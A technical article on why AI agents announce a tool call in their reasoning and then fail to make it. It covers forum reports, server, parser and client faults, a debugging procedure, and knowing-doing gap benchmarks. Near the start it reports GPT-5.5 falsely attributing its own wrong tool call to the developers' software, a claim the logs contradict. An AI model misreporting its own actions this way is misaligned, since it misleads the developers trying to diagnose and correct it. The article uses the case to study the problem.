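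A model's explanation can also attribute its own error to other software. In *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, developers described GPT-5.5 running `crawl`, a tool for reading websites, with the shell command `cd /workspace && pwd` as its argument. Its explanation was that it had called `ci_exec`, the correct tool, and that the developers' software had misrouted the request.

The developers' logs showed a request for `crawl`. They worked out that a streaming fault might have corrupted the tool's name, but it could not also have changed the argument's label from `command` to `seed_url` and left a valid call. They hadn't kept the raw stream, so they couldn't rule out every fault, but their evidence is much better than the model's account. Someone replied, "Your API call history is the truth, not an interview with the AI," and pointed out that the interface the developers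 were using doesn't keep reasoning between turns, so GPT-5.5 could not have consulted whatever reasoning led to the call.

### How much weight the reports can bear

Together, the reports make it very likely that models sometimes state a plan to call a tool and then don't. Independent developers describe this in models from Google, OpenAI and the makers of GLM, and Anthropic documents it in its own models. Fewer reports concern plans stated in the thoughts, and most of those are about Gemini.

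Forum posts can't show how common the failure is. Developers whose tools work don't post about it, while those who have the problem search for the symptom and end up in the same thread. Suppose models should call a tool in ten million turns a day, and one in 100,000 of those turns fails this way. That would be a hundred failures a day, which could keep a thread busy, but so could a failure rate of 10%. Measuring the rate requires counting the turns that worked as well as those that failed.

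The posts also rarely show whether the summary matched the raw reasoning, which most of these developers couldn't see. infinitebibliography hosted the model and could have posted any raw reasoning it generated, but quoted only the visible reply.

A user posted a long stretch of what looks like unsummarised reasoning in *Gemini 3 pro fast ruminating after was asked one simple question*. The user had asked Gemini 3 Pro which file format to look for when downloading 3D models. The reasoning reaches an answer early, then continues for several minutes about how to deliver it. The plan changes from calling a tool named `notify_user` to using plain text, and goes back to `notify_user` several times.

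The text eventually mentions an error in which the tool's name is unknown. The tool had worked earlier in the session, and the reasoning suggests that it disappeared when the user switched off a planning mode. That guess could be wrong, but from the error a developer would know to check which tools the program had declared for that turn. The summary "I'll use notify_user to give the answer" would have accurately reflected several lines of this text but omitted the error.

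## Finding where a missing tool call was lost

Suppose a developer's log contains the summary "I'll call get_weather for Boston" and the finish reason `STOP`, but no call. At least five faults could produce this log.

| Fault | What the model generated | What else the developer may find |
|---|---|---|
| No call generated | An answer, or nothing after the reasoning | Few or no tokens beyond the visible text |
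| Invalid call withheld by the server | A call with broken syntax, or to an undeclared function | Usually an error code instead of `STOP` |
| Call in the wrong channel | A call inside the reasoning or the answer | Arguments or markup in the text |
| Valid call dropped by the parser | A correct call | An empty list of calls |
| Call lost by the client library | A correct call, which the server returned | The call in the server's response but not in the program |

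NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, a guide for users of its model-serving software Dynamo, warns that model faults and parser faults look the same in the response. Developers can't tell them apart from the thought summary either, because the same plan could come before any of the five. They have to look at what surrounds the summary, or change the request and see what happens.

### No call generated

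Some responses are too short to contain a call. Anthropic says the empty responses that Claude sometimes returns after a tool result are only 2 or 3 tokens long. A call to `get_weather` with a city takes more tokens than that, so a parser can't have lost one from these responses.

Gemini's `MAX_TOKENS` code can mean that reasoning used up the output limit before the model made the call. *Interleaved Thinking with Tool Calls*, a guide to LocalAI's software for running models on one's own hardware, gives `length` as the equivalent code. Claude can also reach the limit partway through a call, leaving an incomplete call in the response.

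When the finish reason is ordinary, the fault may lie in the model or in the software that prepares its input. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who found the software at fault when running Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM serving program. On a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service returned 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The engineer's copy returned 218 valid calls, and 3,705 of its responses ended in `stop`.

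The main cause was the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single text that a model continues. Kimi's template should end that text with markers that open the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly declares, so it silently dropped the setting that adds these markers. The model therefore received the user's message with no sign that it should reply, and continued in plain text.

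The engineer found this by building the full prompt by hand and sending it to a lower-level interface that skips vLLM's template step, which made most of the failures disappear. In a log, those failures would have looked exactly like a model ignoring its tools. In a sense the model was ignoring its tools, but nothing was wrong with its weights.

### Invalid calls that the server withholds

Google's code `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` shows that the model attempted a call. In the forum thread *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, a developer deliberately reproduced this failure. They declared a single tool named `think`, told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it absolutely had to call `get_weather`, which didn't exist, and asked about the weather in Tokyo. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, 6 out of 7 responses returned this code. On Google's developer API, the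 same request failed about 1 time in 10.

These are small numbers, and the second is a rough estimate. If it means one failure in exactly ten runs, at least six of the seven failures would fall on Vertex AI by chance about once in 270 times. So the service used to reach the model probably matters, though the thread doesn't show why. The two services might format the prompt differently, check calls differently, or run slightly different versions of the model.

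A Google employee suggested declaring `get_weather`. This would fix the test but not the developer's problem, because the contradictory prompt was deliberately exaggerated. In the real prompt, the developer told the model that it would receive the tool later in the conversation.

Google lists a call to an undeclared function as an example of `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, yet the developer got the code for a malformed call. The code is therefore good evidence that the model tried to call something, but weaker evidence of what went wrong. `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` can also appear when the tool exists. In *How do I terminate a langchain style loops in Gemini*, a developer declared a tool named `echo`, set the calling mode to `NONE`, which forbids calls, and received `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`.

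Google's responses also have a `finishMessage` field, which can contain the withheld call. In *Have any one encountered gemini 2.0 flash tool calling MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL*, truthintale posted a `finishMessage` containing two price look-ups, the first being `print(default_api.get_product_price(barcode = "8852422119615"))`. The model had written Python code instead of a structured call. The function and barcodes are legible, so if the model's thoughts contained a plan to look up those prices, it acted on that plan but used the wrong format.

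A developer in the Vertex AI thread noticed the same Python style, mostly when the arguments were long strings or lists of objects. Google's Python library returned the finish message as `None`, so the developer had to look for it in the AI Studio logs.

Another developer in that thread blamed newlines and quotation marks that the model failed to escape inside arguments. This developer added "Ensure all string values in function call arguments are properly JSON-escaped" to the system prompt and reported that the malformed rate fell from about 15% to about 2%. The post gives no counts or dates for the two rates, and it also advertises the developer's own repair library. A sentence in the prompt can only work by changing what the model generates, so if the drop is real, most of the withheld calls were probably invalid, rather than valid calls that Google's parser had misread.

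The server's check seems to be a separate stage. In *Cursor throws 'MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL' when using Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash*, the error text includes the name `function_call_filter`. Cursor displayed this under the misleading heading "Unable to reach the model provider", although Google's server had evidently replied.

The developer who started the Vertex AI thread wanted Google to stop withholding these calls. According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic return a malformed call as an ordinary response, so the developer's program can prompt the model to fix it. Moonshot's service prevents the model from generating tokens that don't match a declared tool. The engineer's vLLM copy had no such restriction, and after the repairs it still called undeclared tools, such as an `img_gen` tool that appeared only in the conversation's history. The same mistake can therefore reach a developer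 as an error code or as a bad call, or never occur, depending on who runs the model.

### One argument, empty or filled

Complicated tool-call arguments appeared repeatedly in the forum reports, but most of the developers who reported them changed several things at once. *Gemini 3 Pro unable to call MCP tools*, the thread where a model looped in its thoughts instead of looking up a GitHub username, includes a small controlled comparison.

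The agent had to go through MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and their tools. Its `call_tool_read` function took the name of the target tool, that tool's arguments as a string, and an object called `intent`. The post compares two calls that differ only in this object:

- With `"intent": {}`, the call went through. MCPProxy received it and returned an error, because `intent` lacked the required field `operation_type`.
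- With `"intent": {"operation_type": "read"}`, the request aborted with an "improper format stop reason" and never reached MCPProxy.

The agent couldn't succeed either way, which may explain the loop. The empty version shows that the agent had a working connection to MCPProxy, had permission to use it, and could generate a call to the right function. The failure happened before the proxy and depended on the nested object's contents.

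The post concludes that the parser was at fault, but the comparison doesn't show that. The model could have generated the filled object in invalid syntax, or the parser could have rejected a valid object. The post doesn't include the raw output, which would show which happened, or the number of attempts.

MCPProxy's *Intent Declaration* now describes these details as separate strings instead of a nested object, for compatibility with models such as Gemini. The program works out the operation type from the function's name. This sensible workaround would help whether the fault was in the model or the parser.

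Nested arguments don't always cause errors. In *Function call tool with 'additionalProperties' in 'parameters_json_schema' fail with MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL*, Raanan blamed the failure on a schema that let the model invent its own field names, one for each of a person's children. A Google employee ran the sample code with the latest Python library and got no error.

### Calls in the answer

Sometimes the model writes the call in the text shown to the user. In *gemini-3.5-flash-lite verbalizes its function call*, a developer had told the model to make exactly one bookkeeping call with every response. The model answered a French-speaking user and then added a tag containing the name `mandatory_tool` and its arguments. The response contained no `functionCall` part, so the tag went to the user. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the choice of tokens less random, did not make the failure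 predictable.

The tag also contained the name `default_api`, which is not in the developer's prompt or tools. The same name appears in the Python code that truthintale posted, from a model released much earlier. The developer suspects that the name comes from a format used in training, and its appearance in both cases makes this more plausible. If so, similar faults in the model may have produced a withheld call on one occasion and visible text on another, depending on whether the server recognised the output as an attempted call.

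A tool call that leaks into the reply text may be hard to recognize. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a medical intake assistant thanked a patient named Jamie and printed a block of JSON with Jamie's name, date of birth and four other details. These were the six arguments of `collect_basic_information`, the function the model should have called. The text didn't include the function's name, so software searching for it would have missed the call.

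Google's infrastructure has also caused misplaced output. When developers complained in *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled*, a Google employee suspected an unrelated infrastructure change, and Google rolled it back. Later posts describe similar problems. In March 2026, a company with a browser-controlling agent reported that Gemini 3 Flash was filling users' chats with paragraphs of deliberation between tool calls. The company had checked that its software handled reasoning separately, but this text arrived labelled as an answer. A plan in the answer may therefore be mislabelled reasoning rather than text meant for the user.

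### Calls in the reasoning

A tool call inside the reasoning is the most confusing fault for anyone who relies on thought summaries. The clearest evidence of it comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, because anyone can run them and read the output.

ZenoAFfectionate (2026) saw Qwen3.5 write complete, valid tool calls before the marker that closes its reasoning, and proposed a fix to vLLM in *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think*. vLLM moves everything before that marker into a `reasoning` field, then searches only the remaining text for calls. The developer therefore receives an empty `tool_calls` list, and the missing call is in the `reasoning` field.

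Other users confirmed the problem. One tried the repair with Qwen3.6, and the share of clean runs rose from about 20% to about 40%. That is roughly four more successes in 20 runs, which could easily be luck. The user had also switched reasoning off, so there was less for the repair to fix.

LocalAI reports a similar bug in llama.cpp, another program for running models. With Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, tool calls can end up in the `reasoning_content` field instead of `tool_calls`.

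jatseng-ai (2026), in *reasoning*, another proposed repair to vLLM, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.1 also put its tool calls inside the reasoning once the prompt exceeded about 8,000 tokens, and that vLLM then returned `stop`. This can make tools work in short chats and fail in long ones. Users of Gemini in Cursor described the same pattern, but nobody has shown that Gemini fails for this reason.

It isn't obvious whether the model or the parser is at fault. ZenoAFfectionate changed the parser to look in one more place and left the model's behaviour alone. allanchan339 (2026), in *qwen3.6-enhanced.jinja*, changed the chat template instead. An earlier template had wrapped past turns in artificial reasoning sections even when they contained no reasoning. Combined with a badly formed history, this could make the model appear to be still thinking. A user in *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*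 reported that allanchan339's template for Qwen3.5 had completely stopped the leaks.

For some models, a tool call during the reasoning is not an error. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI's guide for companies that host its open models, Kundel (2025) says that gpt-oss can call tools as part of its chain of thought, so a parser for gpt-oss has to handle such calls.

Suppose a hosted model with private reasoning made the same mistake as Qwen3.5. The summariser would receive a complete call to `get_weather` as part of the reasoning, and would quite likely turn it into "I'll call get_weather for Boston". The developer would conclude that the model had planned a call but never written it, when the model had written the entire call inside its reasoning. There is no evidence that this happens with Gemini, but only Google could check.

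### Valid calls that the parser drops

The engineer working on Kimi K2 also found calls that vLLM had discarded because of their labels. Kimi's official format gives each call a label such as `functions.search:2`. When the conversation's history contained labels from another system, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser split the label at the full stop to find the function's name, so it raised an error on `search:2` and discarded the whole call.

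Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them. After repairs to the template, the engineer's copy returned 1,007 valid calls according to the results table, though the text gives 971. Correct prompts also made the odd labels rarer.

A missing parser has much the same effect. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026) describes voice agents that read their tool calls aloud to customers, beginning "call colon finish underscore conversation". Each family of models writes calls in its own notation, and a hosting company that hasn't set up a parser for that notation passes the call on as plain text. Reasoning models need a second parser to separate the thoughts from the rest of the output.

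Wilson writes for LiveKit, which sells hosting that includes these parsers, and overstates the case by claiming that changing the prompt can't help once a call appears in the text. Google presumably has a parser for Gemini, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still wrote a call as text. So a leaked call may come from a missing parser or from a model that didn't use the notation its parser expects.

In some cases, the remaining text doesn't show whether the model or the server lost the call. In *DeepSeek-V3 tool_choice="auto", not working but tool_choice="required" is working*, a vLLM user got a 15-token response with the location "San Francisco, CA" in JSON, a marker that closes a call, and an empty `tool_calls` list. The opening marker and the function's name were missing. The model may never have generated them, but vLLM could also have removed the marker. jatseng-ai found that vLLM removes GLM's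 opening marker and leaves the body of the call.

### Calls that the client library loses

With automatic function calling, Google's Python client library runs the function the model calls and returns the result to the model, so the developer doesn't have to write that loop. In June 2026, a developer reported that the loop broke when responses were streamed (*Gemini 3.5 Flash with streamGenerateContent + automatic function calling stops*, 2026).

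The developer's agent answered questions about public statistics. When asked for a town's birth rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash called a search function, which found a matching dataset. The stream then ended in `STOP` with empty text, when the model should have fetched the figure or replied. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked in the same program.

Google reproduced the fault in its library, said it was working on a fix, and recommended the non-streaming method in the meantime. Because Google wrote the software, its confirmation and workaround make this unusually strong evidence for a forum report.

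Google didn't explain the cause in its reply. The developer's log shows one request to the server before the function ran and none afterwards. If the log is complete, the library never sent the result back, so the model couldn't make its next call. A developer reading thoughts from the first request might find a plan to look up the figure after the search and wrongly conclude that the model had abandoned the plan.

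### What the token counts reveal

Token counts can help to distinguish output that the model never generated from output that went missing. Google defines the total for a request as

$$T = P + C + U + R,$$

where $P$ is the number of prompt tokens, $C$ the tokens in the generated candidates (the response itself), $U$ the prompt tokens from tool use, and $R$ the thought tokens.

In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a developer reported a response with 3,688 prompt tokens, 2,945 candidate tokens, 1,737 thought tokens and a total of 8,370. The finish reason was `STOP`, and the only part in the response was marked as a thought. The numbers add up exactly with $U = 0$:

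$$3{,}688 + 2{,}945 + 0 + 1{,}737 = 8{,}370.$$

Google counts thoughts separately, so the model apparently generated 2,945 tokens that were not thoughts, but the developer received none of them as an answer. This suggests that the output was lost or mislabelled. The developer had called the service without Google's library and got the same result with and without streaming, so neither the library nor the streaming code is a likely cause.

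The counts are consistent with several explanations. The server might have deleted an answer, or labelled it as a thought, in which case the text was still in the response. The developer could have checked the second possibility by reading the thought part, but the post doesn't include it. Google might also count the thought summary among the candidate tokens, which would mean that less output is missing. The request also had Google Search switched on, which runs on Google's servers, so the missing output may have been an answer, an attempted search, or both. The developer doesn't report trying the request without Search.

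In *Finish Reason*, Shivam_Kumar5 posted a very different response. The user had asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to "show me my tweets". The response also ended in `STOP`, but it listed 686 prompt tokens, 0 output tokens and a total of 686. Under Google's formula, this total leaves no tokens for a call, an answer or reasoning, which suggests that the model generated nothing.

But these counts came through LangChain, a library that converts responses from many companies into one format. If LangChain had calculated the total itself from the prompt and the output, it could have left out thought tokens. Google's server might also report zero when it withholds what the model generated. The thread ends after a Google employee asks for the code and suggests checking whether a safety system had stopped the response.

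Such counts are more informative if a developer first measures a few successful calls. If a normal call to `get_weather` adds about 20 candidate tokens (an invented figure), a failed response with 0 candidate tokens probably never contained the call, but one with 20 and no visible output probably did.

### A debugging procedure

Many of these failures are intermittent, so a single successful retry is weak evidence that a change fixed the problem. One developer in the Vertex AI thread said the same request worked about 70% of the time. At that rate, a change that does nothing would still be followed by nine successes in a row about 4% of the time. For a fault that occurs in 2% of requests, a developer would need about 150 successes in a row for similar confidence. The best test is therefore to save the exact request that failed, with its full history, and run it many times before and after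 each change.

The steps below start with evidence that the developer may already have.

1. Read the finish reason and the finish message. `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` and `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` rule out a model that never tried, and the message may contain the attempt. A length code means that the output limit cut the response short. On Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a newer code, `CONTINUATION`, for long responses that the program has to request in instalments, so the call may be in the next one. `STOP` rules out very little. It doesn't even rule out a successful call, since Long_Peng, in *The finish_reason is 'stop' instead of 'tool_calls' in OpenAI-compatible endpoint*, reported that one of Google's interfaces returned `stop` where the code for a tool call belonged. The program should look for the call itself.

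2. Compare the token counts with the visible output. If the server reports no output tokens, the parser and the client library probably didn't lose anything. If it reports many more than the visible text could account for, the model generated something that the developer hasn't received. Counts that have passed through another library need checking against the server's own response.

3. Read the raw output, if the model's host allows it. On Dynamo, adding `"logprobs": true` to a non-streaming request returns every generated token, and joining these together reconstructs the text from before the parser touched it. A valid call in this text clears the model and points to the parser or something after it. If the call is absent, the parser is probably innocent, and the next thing to check is the prompt that the chat template produced. There is an awkward gap, however: for several reasoning models,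 NVIDIA says this method recovers only the answer channel, so it would miss a call inside the reasoning. Google's response format also has a field for token probabilities, but its definition doesn't mention thoughts or withheld calls.

4. Send the same request without streaming, and preferably without the client library. If the call now arrives reliably, the model can generate it from this input, and the fault lies in the streaming path or the library. If the call is still missing, streaming isn't necessary for the failure. A direct request that fails also clears the library.

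5. Force a call, using Gemini's `ANY` mode or its equivalent. Success shows that the model can call the function and the program can receive the result. It doesn't prove that the model had previously decided against calling, because forced calls may take a different route through the software. The DeepSeek user's calls worked when forced, although in automatic mode the model had already written at least part of one. If forced calls also fail, the model's choice of whether to call can't be the whole explanation.

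6. Simplify the schema. The developer can replace nested objects with strings, or cut the function down to one short argument. If this works, the connection and the tool's permissions are fine, and the trouble involves generating or parsing the original structure. Only the raw output can show which. If even the simplest function fails, complicated arguments aren't the cause.

7. Try the same weights with another provider. If the call works there, the weights alone aren't to blame. If it fails everywhere, the fault may be in the weights or in the chat template distributed with them, which is where Moonshot made its main repair to Kimi K2. Kundel recommends a test suite for hosts of gpt-oss, with a target of no invalid requests and a pass rate above 90%. Valid calls aren't enough, however. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counted 1,958 calls from Kimi K2 Thinking on Moonshot's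 main service and 1,703 on Fireworks, another host. Every call on both was valid, so a developer checking only for errors would have missed the difference. Gemini's weights are private, and the nearest substitute is to send the request through both Vertex AI and the developer API. If only one of them fails, the developer has a workaround and a much better bug report, but finding the cause still requires Google's logs.

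## How often stated plans and actions differ in benchmark runs

Measuring how well a stated plan predicts a tool call requires counting the turns in which the model carried out its plan as well as those in which it didn't. A developer investigating a missing call has little reason to read the model's thoughts from the successful turns, because they caused no trouble. Benchmarks make the full count possible because they run a model on a fixed set of tasks and record what it does whether or not it succeeds.

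### What a debugger doesn't see

In an invented example, an agent runs for 1,000 turns. In 400 of them, its thoughts contain a plan to call a tool, and in 380 of those it makes the call. In the other 20 it doesn't, although the task needs it. In five more turns, the task needs a call but the agent neither plans nor makes one. In the remaining 595 turns, the agent states no plan to call a tool, and it either makes a call anyway or doesn't need one.

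| | Plan in the thoughts | No plan in the thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| A needed call is missing | 20 | 5 |
| No needed call is missing | 380 | 595 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

A researcher with all 1,000 turns finds that the agent carried out 380 of its 400 stated plans (95%). A developer who looks only at the 25 missing calls finds a stated plan for 20 of them (80%). Both percentages are correct, but the developer could easily conclude that the agent's plans mean very little. Forum posts about missing calls can mislead in the same way, because they leave out the turns where the agent did what it planned.

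The 80% doesn't show that stating a plan makes the agent more likely to drop a call, either. To test that, we would need to know in how many of the 595 uneventful turns the agent made a needed call without announcing it. If there were 95, the agent missed 5 of 100 unannounced calls, the same 5% failure rate as for announced ones. If there were only 5, it missed half of its unannounced calls, and it would be much more likely to make a call it had announced. The developer would see the same 25 failures in both cases. An agent that always announced its calls would have stated a plan for 100% of the calls it missed, even if it rarely missed any.

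The plans are still useful for sorting the failures. In 20 of the 25, the agent had apparently worked out that it needed a tool, so rewriting the tool's description to explain when to use it probably wouldn't help, though it might in the other five.

### Scoring a turn

Filling in a table like this from real runs requires rules for deciding when a plan and an action agree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed set in *When Agents Look the Same*, though their aim was to detect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. They did this by checking whether models share habits that the task doesn't require. They ran 18 models from eight companies on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's behaviour with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

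The judge looks for an explicit intention to call a tool, such as "Let me call...", in the model's thoughts or its reply to the user. It then compares what it finds with the calls the model made and chooses one of five labels. The weather examples below are invented.

| Label | When it applies | What the model does after "I'll call `get_weather` for Boston" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The call matches the plan, or there is neither a plan nor a call | Calls `get_weather` for Boston |
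| Tool mismatch | The model calls a different tool | Calls `search_web` |
| Parameter mismatch | The model calls the right tool with other arguments | Calls `get_weather` for Denver |
| Omission | The planned call never happens | Answers in text |
| Hallucinated action | The model makes a call that it didn't announce and that the context doesn't explain | Not applicable, since there was a plan |

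The judge's instructions include rules to prevent false alarms. A planned call counts as an omission only if it is missing from the entire turn, so the label doesn't apply when a model keeps thinking between stating a plan and making the call, or states two plans in a row and then makes both calls. A call doesn't count as a hallucinated action if its purpose or arguments come from earlier in the conversation.

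These rules matter for tasks like the one with flight AA100, where the model must check the flight before booking a taxi. Suppose its thoughts begin "I'll check the flight and then book the taxi." A scorer who looked only at the next call would find `check_flight` and count the taxi as an omission. Under the rule for delayed calls, the scorer counts an omission only if the model hasn't booked the taxi by the end of the turn.

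But the instructions make no exception for a plan that the model withdraws or a conditional plan whose condition isn't met. If the thoughts included "I'll book a taxi if the flight is late" and the flight was on time, a judge that applied the instructions literally would record an omission. A sensible judge might not, but the instructions leave that decision to the judge.

The scheme also measures only whether the text and the action agree, not whether the action was right. In the invented run of 1,000 turns, the five failures with no plan and no call would count as consistent.

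Yang and colleagues don't report how often any of the five labels occurred. The labels feed into an "alignment" score from 1 to 5 that measures how closely two models resemble each other, so two models that both kept dropping planned calls would score highly. Compared with Claude, the thinking version of Kimi K2 scored 3.51 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.81, but these scores don't measure how often either model carried out its plans. The judge has to name a label for each model when it explains its score, so the labels shouldn't be difficult to count. Each label would cover a whole task stage, however, such as verifying a customer's identity, because the judge reads everything a model wrote in that stage together.

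### Written reasoning compared with choices

Other researchers report rates for a related problem they call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model appears to know what to do and then does something else. The rates are high, but the researchers define "knowing" in different ways, and most of them don't measure stated plans.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing a model's written reasoning with its next action. They had Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, play a game with a row of coloured buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average, and the player tries to earn as much as possible in 50 presses. On each press, the player can collect a reward from the best button found so far or try a less familiar one that might pay more.

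A standard algorithm for this problem, called UCB, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the paper's worked examples, the score of button $a$ is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. In one of these examples, the player has pressed green four times for an average of 0.54, which gives a score of 1.04. Red has an average of 1.13 from three presses, so it scores 1.71 and is the right choice. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats any.

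The researchers told Gemma to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted the written rationale as correct if the button it scored highest was the true highest, which happened 87% of the time. Yet even after a correct rationale, Gemma chose that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the greedy choice, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this at 64%.)

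By these definitions, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same once the player has tried every button. So Gemma can only have made a greedy mistake while some button was still untried, by returning to a familiar button when the algorithm would have chosen a new one. This fits the paper's finding that, when the researchers made Gemma try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm.

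The researchers checked Gemma's calculation, not whether it announced a choice, so the 21% isn't the share of stated plans that Gemma carried out. Gemma could score yellow highest in its rationale, end with "so I'll press red", and then press red. Its action would match its stated plan, but the plan would contradict the calculation. Gemma 2 is also an old model that wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models.

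Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, in 50 scenarios. The model could not see problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier directly, and had to infer them from noisy weekly reports. The function for placing its weekly order required a `rationale` argument, in which the model explained its thinking. A grader model, GPT-5 mini, read each rationale and listed the problems it named.

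All four models were good at noticing problems. They named 84% to 88% of them, on average less than half a week after the problem began. Their costs were much less similar. The researchers scored each run as

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $C_{\text{agent}}$ is the model's total cost, $C_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the cost of a program that calculates the probability of each problem from the same reports the model receives. (The program has one advantage, since it knows the simulation's true probabilities.) GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged −0.13 and −0.23, so they did worse than the rule that ignores the warnings, despite naming the problems slightly sooner than the other two.

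In the scenarios with long disruptions, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the model had correctly named a problem. Many of these shortages may have had causes other than a failure to act on the diagnosis. Across all scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it diagnosed a problem and 19% of the weeks when it missed one. The other models showed the same pattern, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage can also result from an order the model placed weeks earlier.

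One of Claude's runs shows how this gap differs from an omission. In week 22 of a scenario with a congested port, Claude had no stock left. It wrote in its rationale that 104 units were already on their way and that ordering more would add to an oversized pipeline, and it ordered nothing. But the units were stuck behind the congestion that Claude had diagnosed. The plan was bad, but Claude carried it out exactly, so Yang and colleagues' judge would presumably have labelled it consistent.

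GPT-5.4's failures look more like omissions. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never used the function that fixes the current price, although its rationales mentioned the spikes. The researchers didn't count how often it also stated a plan to deal with them, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how often its plans and actions differed.

The design also can't measure the most basic omission, planning an order and never placing it, because the rationale is an argument of the order call. The model writes the rationale for the record, so it is more like the preamble in OpenAI's Harmony format than like private reasoning. The scores don't reflect anything the four models wrote in their thoughts before the call.

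### Judgement and ability compared with actions

Some studies measure the gap without using the reasoning from the run. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, used a separate questionnaire to measure what a model knew. They gave the model a task and a list of tools, and asked it to mark each tool as necessary or unnecessary, without doing the task. They then gave it the same task with the tools available and recorded which ones it called.

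For a set of tools $X$ that the model marked or called, and the set $T$ that the task really needed, the score is the overlap between the two:

$$J(X,T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}.$$

If a task needs two tools and the model calls only one of them, the model scores 1/2. If the task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for calling none and 0 for calling any.

To test whether the model is worse at identifying the right tools or at calling them, the researchers compare how often it marked the right tools but called the wrong ones with how often it marked the wrong tools but called the right ones. On 310 tasks that required tools, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which answers without a long chain of thought, did the first in 43.87% of tasks and the second in 1.29%, a gap of 42.58 percentage points. For the thinking version, the figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of 1.96 points.

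The researchers conclude that thinking helps a model turn a correct judgement into a tool call. Another 398 tasks, such as translation and summarising, needed no tools, although the model had some available. The results for these tasks suggest a less favourable explanation.

| Average score | Qwen3-235B instruct | Qwen3-235B thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Tools needed: marks the right ones | 98.7% | 97.7% |
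| Tools needed: calls the right ones | 57.3% | 97.2% |
| No tools needed: marks none | 8.0% | 24.6% |
| No tools needed: calls none | 45.5% | 18.9% |

The instruct version marked at least one tool as necessary in 92% of the tasks that needed none, so its near-perfect judgement on the other tasks may not reflect much knowledge. The tool list included irrelevant tools only in a separate experiment, so in the main one a model could apparently score 100% on tool-dependent tasks by marking every tool as necessary.

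The thinking version called tools more often whether or not the task needed them. It made a call in 81% of the tasks that needed none, up from 55%. Some of the fall from +42.58 to +1.96 may therefore come from calling tools more often in general, which would narrow the gap on tool-dependent tasks even if the model were no better at acting on its judgement.

Thinking doesn't reliably close the gap in other models either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51 on tasks that needed tools. On tasks that didn't need them, GPT-5 marked every tool as unnecessary and then called one anyway in 39% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45%. A developer looking only for missing calls would overlook most of these errors, because they are extra calls.

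These results compare responses to two different prompts. If GPT-5 marks a search tool as unnecessary in the questionnaire but later uses it, its thoughts in the second run might still contain a clear plan to use it. The gap between questionnaire answers and actions would then be large even though GPT-5 carried out every plan stated in its thoughts.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' actions with their ability instead. The researchers gave four small open-weight models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. If it got any attempt wrong, the researchers classed the question as requiring a tool for that model. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it called the tool.

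Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions involved either a missed call that was needed or a call that wasn't. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B failed to make a needed call in 3.5% of problems and made an unneeded one in 38.2%, for a total of 41.7%. Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest total, failed to make a needed call in 39.0% and made an unneeded one in 15.0%.

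The definition of need is strict, since one wrong answer in ten attempts is enough to count as needing the calculator. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of failing at least once in ten attempts. When it does, skipping the calculator counts as a mismatch, even though the model would very probably have given the right answer without it. Using a calculator for an easy sum also counts as a mismatch, though most developers wouldn't mind it.

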